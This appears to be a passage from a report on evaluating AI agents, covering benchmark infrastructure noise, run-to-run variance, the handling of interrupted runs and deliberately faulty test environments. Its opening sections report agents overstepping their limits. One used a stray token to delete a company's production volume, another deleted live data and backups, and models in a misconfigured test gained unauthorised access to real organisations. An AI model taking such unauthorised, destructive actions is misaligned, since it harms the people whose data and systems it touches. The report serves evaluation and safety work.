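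Unlike in a resettable test, the development agent was connected to data that people needed. In a test, it could have ignored the freeze and given wrong advice about recovery without lasting harm, because the tester would have restored the database anyway.

Crane, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, described a similar case in April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane says that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to delete a storage volume. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production volume through the hosting company Railway's API, which took nine seconds.

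Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

Crane and Railway agree on the deletion but describe the safeguards differently. Crane wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume and that Railway's tokens had no limits on what they could do. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, although the company hadn't made that option clear. He also said that Railway kept separate disaster backups and had since recovered all the data. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API began doing so only after the incident.

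Crane also published the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. The model wrote this afterwards, when asked to explain itself, so it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. A resettable test would not have included a forgotten token that worked on the live system, because a test environment normally contains only the credentials that the tester put there.

An agent may also be able to delete the backups. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that Claude Code deleted the live systems and backups of DataTalks.Club, an online community for data specialists, during a server migration. In a clean test environment, the tester keeps a copy of the starting state where the agent can't delete it.

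### Tests that reach real systems

A test environment can be connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that the company believed had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left a connection open, and models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs.

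According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, so they at first mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Testers therefore can't rely on a written statement that a test is isolated. They should check from inside the environment that outside connections fail before the first run, and monitor network traffic during the runs.

Local tests can also damage live data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that an agent deleted about 48,000 live files while cleaning up a test copy, because the copy contained links to the original folders. This account comes from a since-deleted Reddit post, so it is less reliable than the others.

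### What each safeguard costs

A staging copy lets an agent make mistakes without affecting customers, but the company has to pay for a second system and keep its software and data up to date. If the company copies real customer records, it also has to protect them in two places. Staging offers little protection if the agent can find a token for the live system, as the PocketOS case shows.

A dry run lists the changes an agent would make without making them. A reviewer could then see, for example, that a price reduction would apply twice to the same 25 products. Reading the list takes time, and many services don't offer dry runs. The data can also change between the dry run and the real run, so the agent still needs a version check.

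Limited permissions prevent certain mistakes whatever the model outputs. An agent using a token that worked only in staging could not have deleted PocketOS's production volume. Setting up permissions for each job takes time, and the agent will sometimes be interrupted when it legitimately needs more access. The company also has to remove broader tokens from anywhere the agent can read.

Backups limit the damage when prevention fails, as long as the agent can't delete them too. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that a law professor recovered deleted lecture notes from Dropbox. A company has to pay for storage and regularly practise restoring its data. Even with nightly backups, it can lose up to a day of changes, and backups can't unsend an email or return a delivered dishwasher.

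A backup may also cover only some kinds of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS, but was told that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. Delayed deletion, like Railway's 48-hour window, is cheaper than a full backup, but it uses storage for longer and keeps data that a customer may want removed immediately.

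Approval steps take people's time. If an agent makes 300 changes a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, someone spends two and a half hours approving them and will probably stop reading carefully. If only six of the changes are irreversible, reviewing just those takes three minutes. The agent must not be able to approve its own changes, so Crane suggests confirming deletions through a separate channel such as a text message.

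Adding a safeguard can also make an agent less careful. In one of Li's tests, GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would check for an existing action before allowing a retry. When a request was still in progress after a timeout, the model asked the human operator for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%. Its rate of duplicate actions rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't detect unfinished requests either.

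## Unreliable infrastructure inside the test environments themselves

Testers use containers so that every agent works under the same conditions. A container fixes the files and installed software at the start of a run, but it gets its memory, processor time and network connection from the computer it runs on. The model usually runs on another company's servers. If any of these vary, an agent can fail a task in a clean environment for reasons unrelated to its ability.

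### What varies around a container

Much of the evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, such as compiling a program or training a small model. Each task has a stated allowance of memory, processors and time.

- Memory limits may differ from what the tester has written down. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), the prompt tells the agent that its container has 8 GB of memory, but nothing enforces the limit, so runs can exceed it.
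- Processor load depends on what else the machine is doing. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) names the packing of several projects onto one machine as one of two factors that stood out in its Terminal-Bench logs.
- Network access lets outside changes in. Many tasks download packages from public registries (online stores of software) during the run. Terminal-Bench (2026) found nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed since the benchmark was built.
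- Model providers can be slow or return errors, and the delays use up the time allowed for the task. When the research organisation Epoch AI tested the same open models through different providers, some returned rate-limit errors and others cut replies short.

Time limits alone can make a faster harness look much more capable than a slower one. When Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, gave agents more time on Terminal-Bench tasks, a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared, and a 30-point gap with GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points.

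### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began with a mismatch between the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the resource limits. Container software has one setting for the memory it reserves and another for the level at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's stated amount, so if a task specified 4 GB, a container that briefly needed 4.1 GB would be killed, ending the run. The official leaderboard used a service that lets containers exceed the limit for a short time.

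Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the stated amounts to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As stated, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the stated amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, which could be chance (p = 0.40) |
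| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the stated amount mainly prevented crashes. This had little effect on the score because, according to Anthropic, most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. The drop in errors would explain less than half of that rise, even if every run that avoided an error had succeeded. The rest probably came from agents using methods that a smaller container can't support, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

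One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing Python's usual data-science packages, and if the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. A tight limit favors agents that use little memory, and a generous one helps agents that rely on heavy tools. Which limit makes the better test depends on the computer the user will give the agent.

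The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that removing both memory and time limits raised Terminal-Bench scores by 5 to 10 points, with most of the gain coming from a handful of tasks.

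Anthropic recommends setting the kill level above the reserved amount, but low enough that the extra resources don't change the score by more than noise. It also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose the resources for version 4.0, which also gives every task eight hours. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, but the benchmark is a weaker test of which agents are fast enough to be useful.

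### Ten runs of the same agent

Scores also vary when the resources stay the same, because a model can respond differently to the same input. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked. It tested three open models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token). Each of the 12 combinations ran ten times on every problem, for 60,000 runs in total.

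The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4% in one harness, but its individual scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If a developer runs the benchmark once before and once after a change that has no effect, the score will still rise by 3 points or more about 8% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. The models they tested are much weaker than current frontier models, whose scores may vary by different amounts.

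The scores varied about as much as before at a temperature of zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely token. In two such runs on the same task, Qwen3-32B wrote 93 identical tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put its edit in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

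A stable overall score can hide these changes. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs with GPT-4 on a smaller version of SWE-bench all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the problems in at least one run.

### Separating randomness from infrastructure

Repeating a benchmark reduces the effect of randomness but doesn't remove a constant effect of the infrastructure. Let $\mu$ be an agent's average score under reference conditions, $\beta$ the amount by which a particular setup shifts it, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs. The average of $n$ independent runs is then

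$$\bar{r} = \mu + \beta \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma = 1.5$ points, averaging nine runs reduces the random error to 0.5 points. But if one laboratory enforces strict memory limits and another has none, a 6-point difference between their average scores will remain however many runs they do.

Anthropic noticed that scores also varied with the time of day, though it didn't measure this formally. The probable cause was that the model's API was slower when busy. Spreading runs over several days would average out such an effect, which nine runs on one busy afternoon would all share.

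Resetting the environment before each run doesn't fully rule it out as a cause of failure. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679. The paper concludes that the environment can't be responsible because every run started from an identical state. An identical start rules out leftover data, but a service could still slow down during the run.

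### Replaying fixed solutions on different machines

A tester can isolate the effect of the infrastructure by running the same solution repeatedly, without the model. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* with GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, three benchmarks that ask agents to make programs run faster. Each task has a reference patch, an edit that is supposed to speed up the program.

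The researchers ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machine types had the same memory and number of virtual processors, but their processors came from different manufacturers and generations.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original program in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own validity rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
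| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf's typical reference patch hardly changes the program's speed, so even a small fluctuation in running time can make the patch look useless. An agent's score on such a task may depend more on the machine than on the agent's edit. Unusually noisy timings don't explain SWE-Perf's result, since its running times varied less than those of the other two benchmarks.

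GSO's patches usually produce large improvements, but its rule generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 times on every selected test. That requirement is probably why so many patches did not meet the rule even though they always made the program faster.

Passing all 12 replays is also a demanding standard, since a patch with an independent 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. The other 63 GSO tasks may therefore work well enough on a particular machine, but a tester should check them there first.

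*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reduces noise by averaging three timings on a dedicated machine. This makes comparisons on that machine fairer, but doesn't show whether the results hold on a different processor.

### A registry that stops the grader

Infrastructure can also fail after the agent has finished. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that develops coding models, describes rate limits that interfered with Terminal-Bench's graders. A run can go wrong as follows:

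1. The agent solves the task and stops.
2. The grader tries to download the software it needs from a public registry.
3. Many other runs are downloading packages at the same time, so the registry rejects the request.
4. The grader can't run its tests and records a failure.

Infrastructure failures become more likely as a tester starts more runs at once, so running tests in parallel to save time can lower an agent's score. Poolside greatly reduced the failures by storing its own copies of the external dependencies for seven tasks and by adding to the containers the package installer that the graders need.

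Poolside found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified. The tests for eight tasks contact the public website httpbin.org, which can return server errors under heavy load. Another task's tests rely on a page at w3.org that now blocks access. Either problem could make a correct patch fail.

Repairs like these make scores more accurate but harder to compare with older ones. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, and the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by about 12 points. Buchanan and colleagues found that the instructions didn't match the tests in 57% of the repaired tasks, so only part of that gain comes from better infrastructure. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show whether testers need to rerun the agents, regrade their saved work, or do neither.

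### Whether to drop, repeat or fail an interrupted run

When an infrastructure error interrupts a run, the tester can exclude the run, repeat it or count it as a failure. This choice can change the score considerably because longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks that take 15 minutes each and 50 long ones that take three hours each. Without interruptions, the agent solves 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones. If interruptions occur at random, on average once every five hours of running time, about 5% of the short runs and 45% of the long ones will be interrupted.

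| Treatment of interrupted runs | Expected score | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 58% | Ability on a set of tasks that now contains too many short ones |
| Repeat them until they finish | 50% | Ability when the infrastructure works |
| Count them as failures | 44% | How often the agent and this infrastructure together finish the job |

Repeating runs is the best choice for comparing models, and Epoch AI normally does so until no errors remain. *SWE-Residual* (2026) restarts interrupted runs from the same initial state. If only the grader failed, *SWE-Residual* regrades the agent's saved work, so the agent doesn't get a second attempt. Repeats can still favour an agent slightly if its failed attempts take longer than its successful ones, because more of the failures will be interrupted and replaced.

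Counting interruptions as failures makes more sense for a company that wants to know how reliable its own system is. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) keeps errors and timeouts in the total when it calculates accuracy. The resulting accuracy applies to other users only if their infrastructure fails about as often.

Testers also have to decide whether the agent or something outside its control caused an interruption. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by an outside API failure, but still scores runs in which the agent used too much memory. *InfraBench* (2026) repeats a run only if the environment fails before the agent starts, so an agent can't earn another attempt by breaking its own network connection. But an outage later in the run counts against the agent even if the agent didn't cause it. Timeouts are especially hard to classify because delays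 from the agent and from the model provider count toward the same time limit.

Software sometimes determines how errors are counted without notifying the tester. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes research code that omits failed tasks from the results and other code that records errors as zeros. In reinforcement learning, a false zero can also distort training because some methods compare each run's reward with its group's average.

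*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In one benchmark, agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer, and the grader runs only if the conversation ends in a recognised way. A general-purpose harness often ended conversations differently, so the grader checked only 51% of its runs and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. On tasks that use the booking database, this harness scored 13 points lower than a specialised one.

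When Liu graded the missing runs, the general-purpose harness's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%.

Whichever rule testers choose, they should publish the number of interrupted runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when infrastructure errors repeatedly remove runs, the remaining runs no longer represent the intended sample. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action* (2026), only 11 of 2,073 planned runs had no score, so they could change the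 overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point.

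## Building deliberately messy test environments

Rate limits and tight memory limits disrupt test runs by accident. Testers can also cause faults on purpose, which lets them choose what goes wrong, repeat it, and compare the result with a fault-free run. A deliberately messy environment keeps the known answers and easy resets of a clean one and adds selected problems from live systems.

### Turning a clean task into a messy one

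Suppose a tester has an airline replica with 100 booking tasks and wants to know how an agent copes when the seat map fails.

1. Measure the clean score. Without faults, the agent completes 60 of the 100 tasks.
2. Choose where to interfere. The tester can alter network traffic (as WAREX does), replies to tool calls (MCP-Injector and AgentCheck), the page (TimeWarp), the stored data, or the code the agent works on. Here, the tester intercepts requests for the seat map.
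3. Set the type, rate and persistence of the fault. The seat map returns a 503 error in every run, twice, and then works.
4. Fix the random choices. If the faults vary between runs, a seed makes the software generate the same sequence of random numbers each time.
5. Check that every task is still solvable. A person or a script completes each one with the fault switched on.
6. Run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the fault, leaving everything else unchanged.

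A fixed seed doesn't guarantee that two agents meet the same faults. If the software draws a random number for every call, the third call may fail in both runs, but it may be a flight search in one and a payment in the other. It is safer to attach the fault to a particular operation, such as the first two requests for the seat map.

A fault rate per call also puts careful agents at a disadvantage, because an agent that makes extra calls to check its work encounters more faults.

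Using the same tasks for both conditions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the agent completes 50 tasks with the fault. It has lost 15 that it completed before and gained 5 that it had failed. The standard error of the 10-point drop is

$$\frac{\sqrt{15 + 5 - (15-5)^2/100}}{100} \approx 4.4 \text{ points}.$$

If each condition used a different set of 100 tasks, it would be about 7 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance. A broken seat map is unlikely to help an agent, so the five gains show how much its results vary anyway.

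### Gaia2: a phone that changes while the agent works

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service. People wrote 800 tasks in five categories: execution, search, ambiguity, adaptability and time. A further set adds noise to 160 of these tasks. Some tool calls fail at random, the names or arguments of some tools change, and irrelevant events occur, such as spam arriving.

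Gaia2 runs on a platform that Meta Superintelligence Labs describes in *ARE* (2025). Each simulated app stores its own data and offers tools that either read or change it. Task writers can schedule events at a fixed time or make them depend on earlier events. In one example, a user tells the agent to ask his mother for the family's streaming password and forward it to his father. The agent asks in the chat app, but the mother replies by email while the agent is still searching the chats. The agent has to notice the new email and change its plan.

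Many benchmarks pause the environment while the model is thinking, but ARE's clock keeps running. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 had the best overall score (42.1%) but completed none of the time-sensitive tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the model's response time, it completed 34.4% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4's score on these tasks rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. An environment that paused would have hidden this weakness. The researchers adjust ARE's clock for outages and rate limits at the model's provider, so these shouldn't make an agent miss a deadline.

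The running clock also makes tests slightly less repeatable. According to *ARE*, an environment behaves identically if it starts from the same state and seed. But the mother's email may arrive after a fast agent has finished searching the chats, or before a slow one has started.

The software grades a run by comparing the agent's changes with a list of the changes the task requires, ignoring how much the agent read. This method agreed with people on 98% of 450 hand-labelled runs, compared with 72% for a language model alone. The required changes stay the same when a tool fails or a spam email arrives, so the researchers could add noise to existing tasks without writing new answers.

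GPT-5 also had the highest score on the noisy tasks, 35.4%. That score combines failed calls, changed tools and distracting events, so it can't show which caused the most trouble. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### Repetition, rewording and faults in one test

A user's wording can vary as well as the environment. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines both kinds of variation with repeated runs. The benchmark measures

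$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda),$$

the average probability that an agent completes a task in all $k$ runs, when the tester has reworded the instruction to degree $\varepsilon$ and injected faults at level $\lambda$. Repetition alone makes the standard much stricter. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each run, succeeds twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row only 43% of the time.

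Gupta replaced words with synonyms and changed date formats at the lighter rewording level, and added irrelevant details and mid-instruction corrections at the heavier level. Timeouts, rate limits, incomplete replies, changed data formats or stale data affected 17.5% of tool calls at the fault level used in the experiments.

Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heavier rewording. The difference is 14 runs out of 160, but those runs covered only 20 tasks, each repeated eight times per wording. Two tasks that always failed after rewording would be enough to explain it.

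The evidence on faults is weaker still. Faults reportedly lowered success by 7.5 points in one harness and 10 in another. But in a separate test, agents completed 77 of 80 runs with a mixture of faults at the same level, and 75 of 80 when rate limits were the only fault. Gupta concludes from that test that rate limits do the most damage, but a difference of two runs is too small to support a ranking of faults.

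Gupta also advises developers to expect 70–80% success in production if a benchmark reports 90%. The experiments don't justify this rule, because the size of any drop depends on which faults the tester chose to inject. The three-part design is still useful, because an agent that handles faults when the request is clear may fail when the request is also confusing.

### How a robustness score can flatter a weak agent

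A simple way to summarise a paired test is to divide the score with faults by the clean score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define fault robustness and environment robustness as

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{env}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

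Here $\text{Acc}_0$ is the clean success rate, $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ is the rate with injected faults, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{pert}}$ is the rate after changing the format of the data or tools without changing their meaning. If the agent in the seat-map example completes 60% of tasks without the fault and 50% with it, its fault robustness is $50/60 \approx 0.83$.

Gaia2's results show why this ratio should be reported with the original scores. The clean scores below are averages over Gaia2's five main categories. The comparison is rough because the noisy set uses only 160 of the 800 tasks, which may be harder or easier on average than the full set.

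| Model | Clean average | With noise | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking | 40.1% | 31.2% | 0.78 |
| Kimi K2 | 20.7% | 18.8% | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 18.1% | 6.9% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 14.1% | 14.6% | 1.00 |

By this measure, gpt-oss-120b is perfectly robust and GPT-5 is not, although GPT-5 completed more than twice as many of the noisy tasks. Because the ratio is capped at 1, it also omits gpt-oss-120b's slightly higher score with noise, a sign of how much chance affects these figures. Qwen's result shows that the ratio doesn't always favor weak agents.

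A weak agent can look robust because it completes only short tasks, which give faults fewer chances to occur. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks need 5 calls and half need 40, and each call has a 1% chance of a fault that ends the run. When there are no faults, a weak agent completes all the short tasks and none of the long ones, and a strong agent completes everything. With faults, the weak agent's score falls from 50% to 47.5%, so it keeps 95% of its score. The strong agent's score falls from 100% to 81%, so it keeps only 81%, although neither agent can recover from a fault. If the tester compares them only on the tasks that both complete when there are no faults, both keep 95%.

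Rabanser and colleagues calculated both measures for 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general-assistant questions from the GAIA benchmark (the predecessor of Gaia2) and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Most models scored close to the maximum on both measures. The models differed more clearly when the instructions were reworded. The researchers conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully but are vulnerable to superficial changes in wording.

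The faults may have been too rare to support the first half of that conclusion. The injector starts a fault on 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call itself up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The model sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens on

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

of calls. In a run with 10 calls, the chance that the model sees any fault is about 19%. If the researchers ran the code as published, even an agent that failed every time it saw a fault would keep about 81% of its clean score on such runs. Testers should therefore report how many faults reached the model, as well as how many the software started.

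The environment changes were also fairly mild. In one airline task, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and the whole reply moved inside a field called `data`. A model that reads the reply can easily parse all of these. On GAIA, the changes also altered the question, for example by adding "Please" and "Thank you", so the score there partly measures sensitivity to wording.

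### Websites with pop-ups added by an AI

Building a messy website by hand is slow. In WebForge, Yuan and colleagues generate whole sites with four AI agents. The first plans a task and the second builds the website for it. The third repairs defects and adds pop-up advertisements, cookie prompts and network delays. The fourth follows the known solution in a real browser and rejects the task if it can't reach the right answer within 50 steps.

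This last check removed 326 of 1,260 tasks, about a quarter. Without it, an agent could fail because a button didn't work or the stated answer was wrong. But the check may also remove tasks that are merely difficult, if the checking agent can't get past a pop-up that a better agent or a person would close. A person could review a sample of the rejected tasks to estimate how often this happens.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate on the remaining 934 tasks. It completed 75.9% overall, with 86.4% at the easiest level and 58.0% at the hardest. These scores come from sites that already contain the pop-ups and delays, so they don't show how much the noise lowered success. Since WebForge adds the noise in a separate stage, a tester could in principle run each task with and without it.

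The sites consist of static pages that store an order or a form in the visitor's browser. They are easy to share and reset because opening a file is enough to start one. However, there is no real server, and no other customer can, for example, buy the last ticket. The page's code can imitate such events only if the agent that builds the site includes them.

### COBOL that is old only on the surface

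Making code convincingly old is harder than adding a pop-up. *Spec2COBOLRot* describes a method in which GPT-5.4 first writes a clean COBOL program from a specification, then adds bad coding practices found in 14 real payroll programs. These include unused variables and `GO TO` statements, which jump to another part of the code. The model keeps adding them until the program meets targets for size and complexity taken from the real programs, for up to five rounds.

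A tester can give an agent the aged program, ask it to recover the business rules, and compare its answer with the specification. This comparison is reliable only if ageing the program doesn't change what it does. At the smallest size, the aged program produced the same output as the clean one in only five of nine runs. In the other four, an agent that read the code correctly could report a rule that differed from the specification and lose marks for it.

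At larger sizes, the model often reached the targets by adding paragraphs that were nearly copies of existing ones. Two experts on legacy systems recognised some patterns from real code but found the programs too clean overall. The programs had no copybooks, which are everywhere in real COBOL systems. They also closed every `IF` block with an explicit `END-IF`, whereas older code often ends the block with a full stop, which is easy to misplace. The experts considered the method a promising first step but still too synthetic.

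These programs had about the right number of `GO TO` statements but no history that explained them. In real code, an odd jump may exist because of a tax change in 1991, and an agent may need to find that reason before removing the jump. The paper proposes a more realistic method for future work, in which an AI developer would carry out decades of simulated maintenance requests one at a time.

### Why injected faults may mislead

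Fault tests have a similar problem, because the average fault rate can be realistic even when the pattern of faults is not. Gupta, and separately Rabanser and colleagues, chose their own fault rates, and both used mixtures in which timeouts, rate limits and other faults that a retry can often fix were common. MCP-Injector's mixture came from bug reports and consisted almost entirely of permanent faults. An agent that retries patiently would do well in the first two tests and badly in the third. None of the three mixtures is based on a count of the faults that deployed agents meet.

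Permanent faults also make some tasks impossible. Gupta's list includes a rate limit so severe that the service suspends the account. An agent that needs that service and has no alternative can't complete the task. Counting the run as a failure makes the agent's recovery skills look worse than they are. The tester can leave such runs out, or include them and give credit for stopping and reporting the problem accurately. The second option better predicts how useful the agent will be, because users also run into problems that nobody can solve.

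Developers may also train agents on the faults the test uses. Froger and colleagues designed Gaia2's grading partly for reinforcement learning, so a model could practise on the benchmark's simulated apps many thousands of times. It might learn that a failed call always works on the third attempt, or that the message with a strange sender is always irrelevant. Its score on noisy tests would then rise without any improvement on live systems. To detect this, a tester can keep some kinds of fault out of training and measure success on those separately. Changing the random seed isn't enough, because it only rearranges familiar faults.

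The hardest faults are the ones nobody thought to inject. Bot defences and login pages contributed to many of the failed ClawBench runs, but neither is among Gupta's faults or the seven types in Rabanser and colleagues' injector. An agent could therefore get a perfect fault-robustness score and still be unable to enter many of the websites it needs.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their wider set of measures could have given early warning of incidents such as the Replit agent's deletion of a live database. In that case, they cite the severity of the agent's errors and its sensitivity to reworded instructions, rather than its robustness to faults or changes in its environment. They made this argument after the incident, when the right test is much easier to name, and they didn't test the Replit agent.

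### What logs from real deployments would add

Companies that run agents could replace the invented rates with measured ones, using their logs to find how often each kind of fault occurs, how long it lasts, and which faults happen together.

Testers can prepare for such data by measuring each kind of fault separately. If a share $w_j$ of real runs meets condition $j$, and the agent completes a share $s_j$ of test runs under that condition, its expected success rate is

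$$S = \sum_j w_j s_j.$$

Suppose an agent completes 90% of runs without faults, 80% with a transient fault and 20% with a permanent one. At one company, 18% of runs meet a transient fault and 2% a permanent one, so the expected success rate is 87%. At another, 2% meet a transient fault and 18% a permanent one, so the expected rate is 77%. Faults affect a fifth of runs at both companies, but the second should expect about 1.7 times as many failures. A single test score for mixed faults would not show this difference.

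Logs are also incomplete. They usually miss silent faults, and what they record depends on the agent that produced them. An agent that retries 20 times during one outage records 20 errors, while one that gives up records a single error. People also stop giving an agent jobs it has failed before, so the hardest tasks gradually disappear from the record. Companies may be unwilling to publish logs that contain customers' details or reveal weaknesses.

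A company could use its logs to check whether its messy test environment is realistic. It could run five or six agents with known success rates on real work through clean and messy versions of the same tasks, and see which scores are closer to the real ones. If the messy scores predict real success no better than the clean ones, the added faults have made the test harder without making it more realistic.
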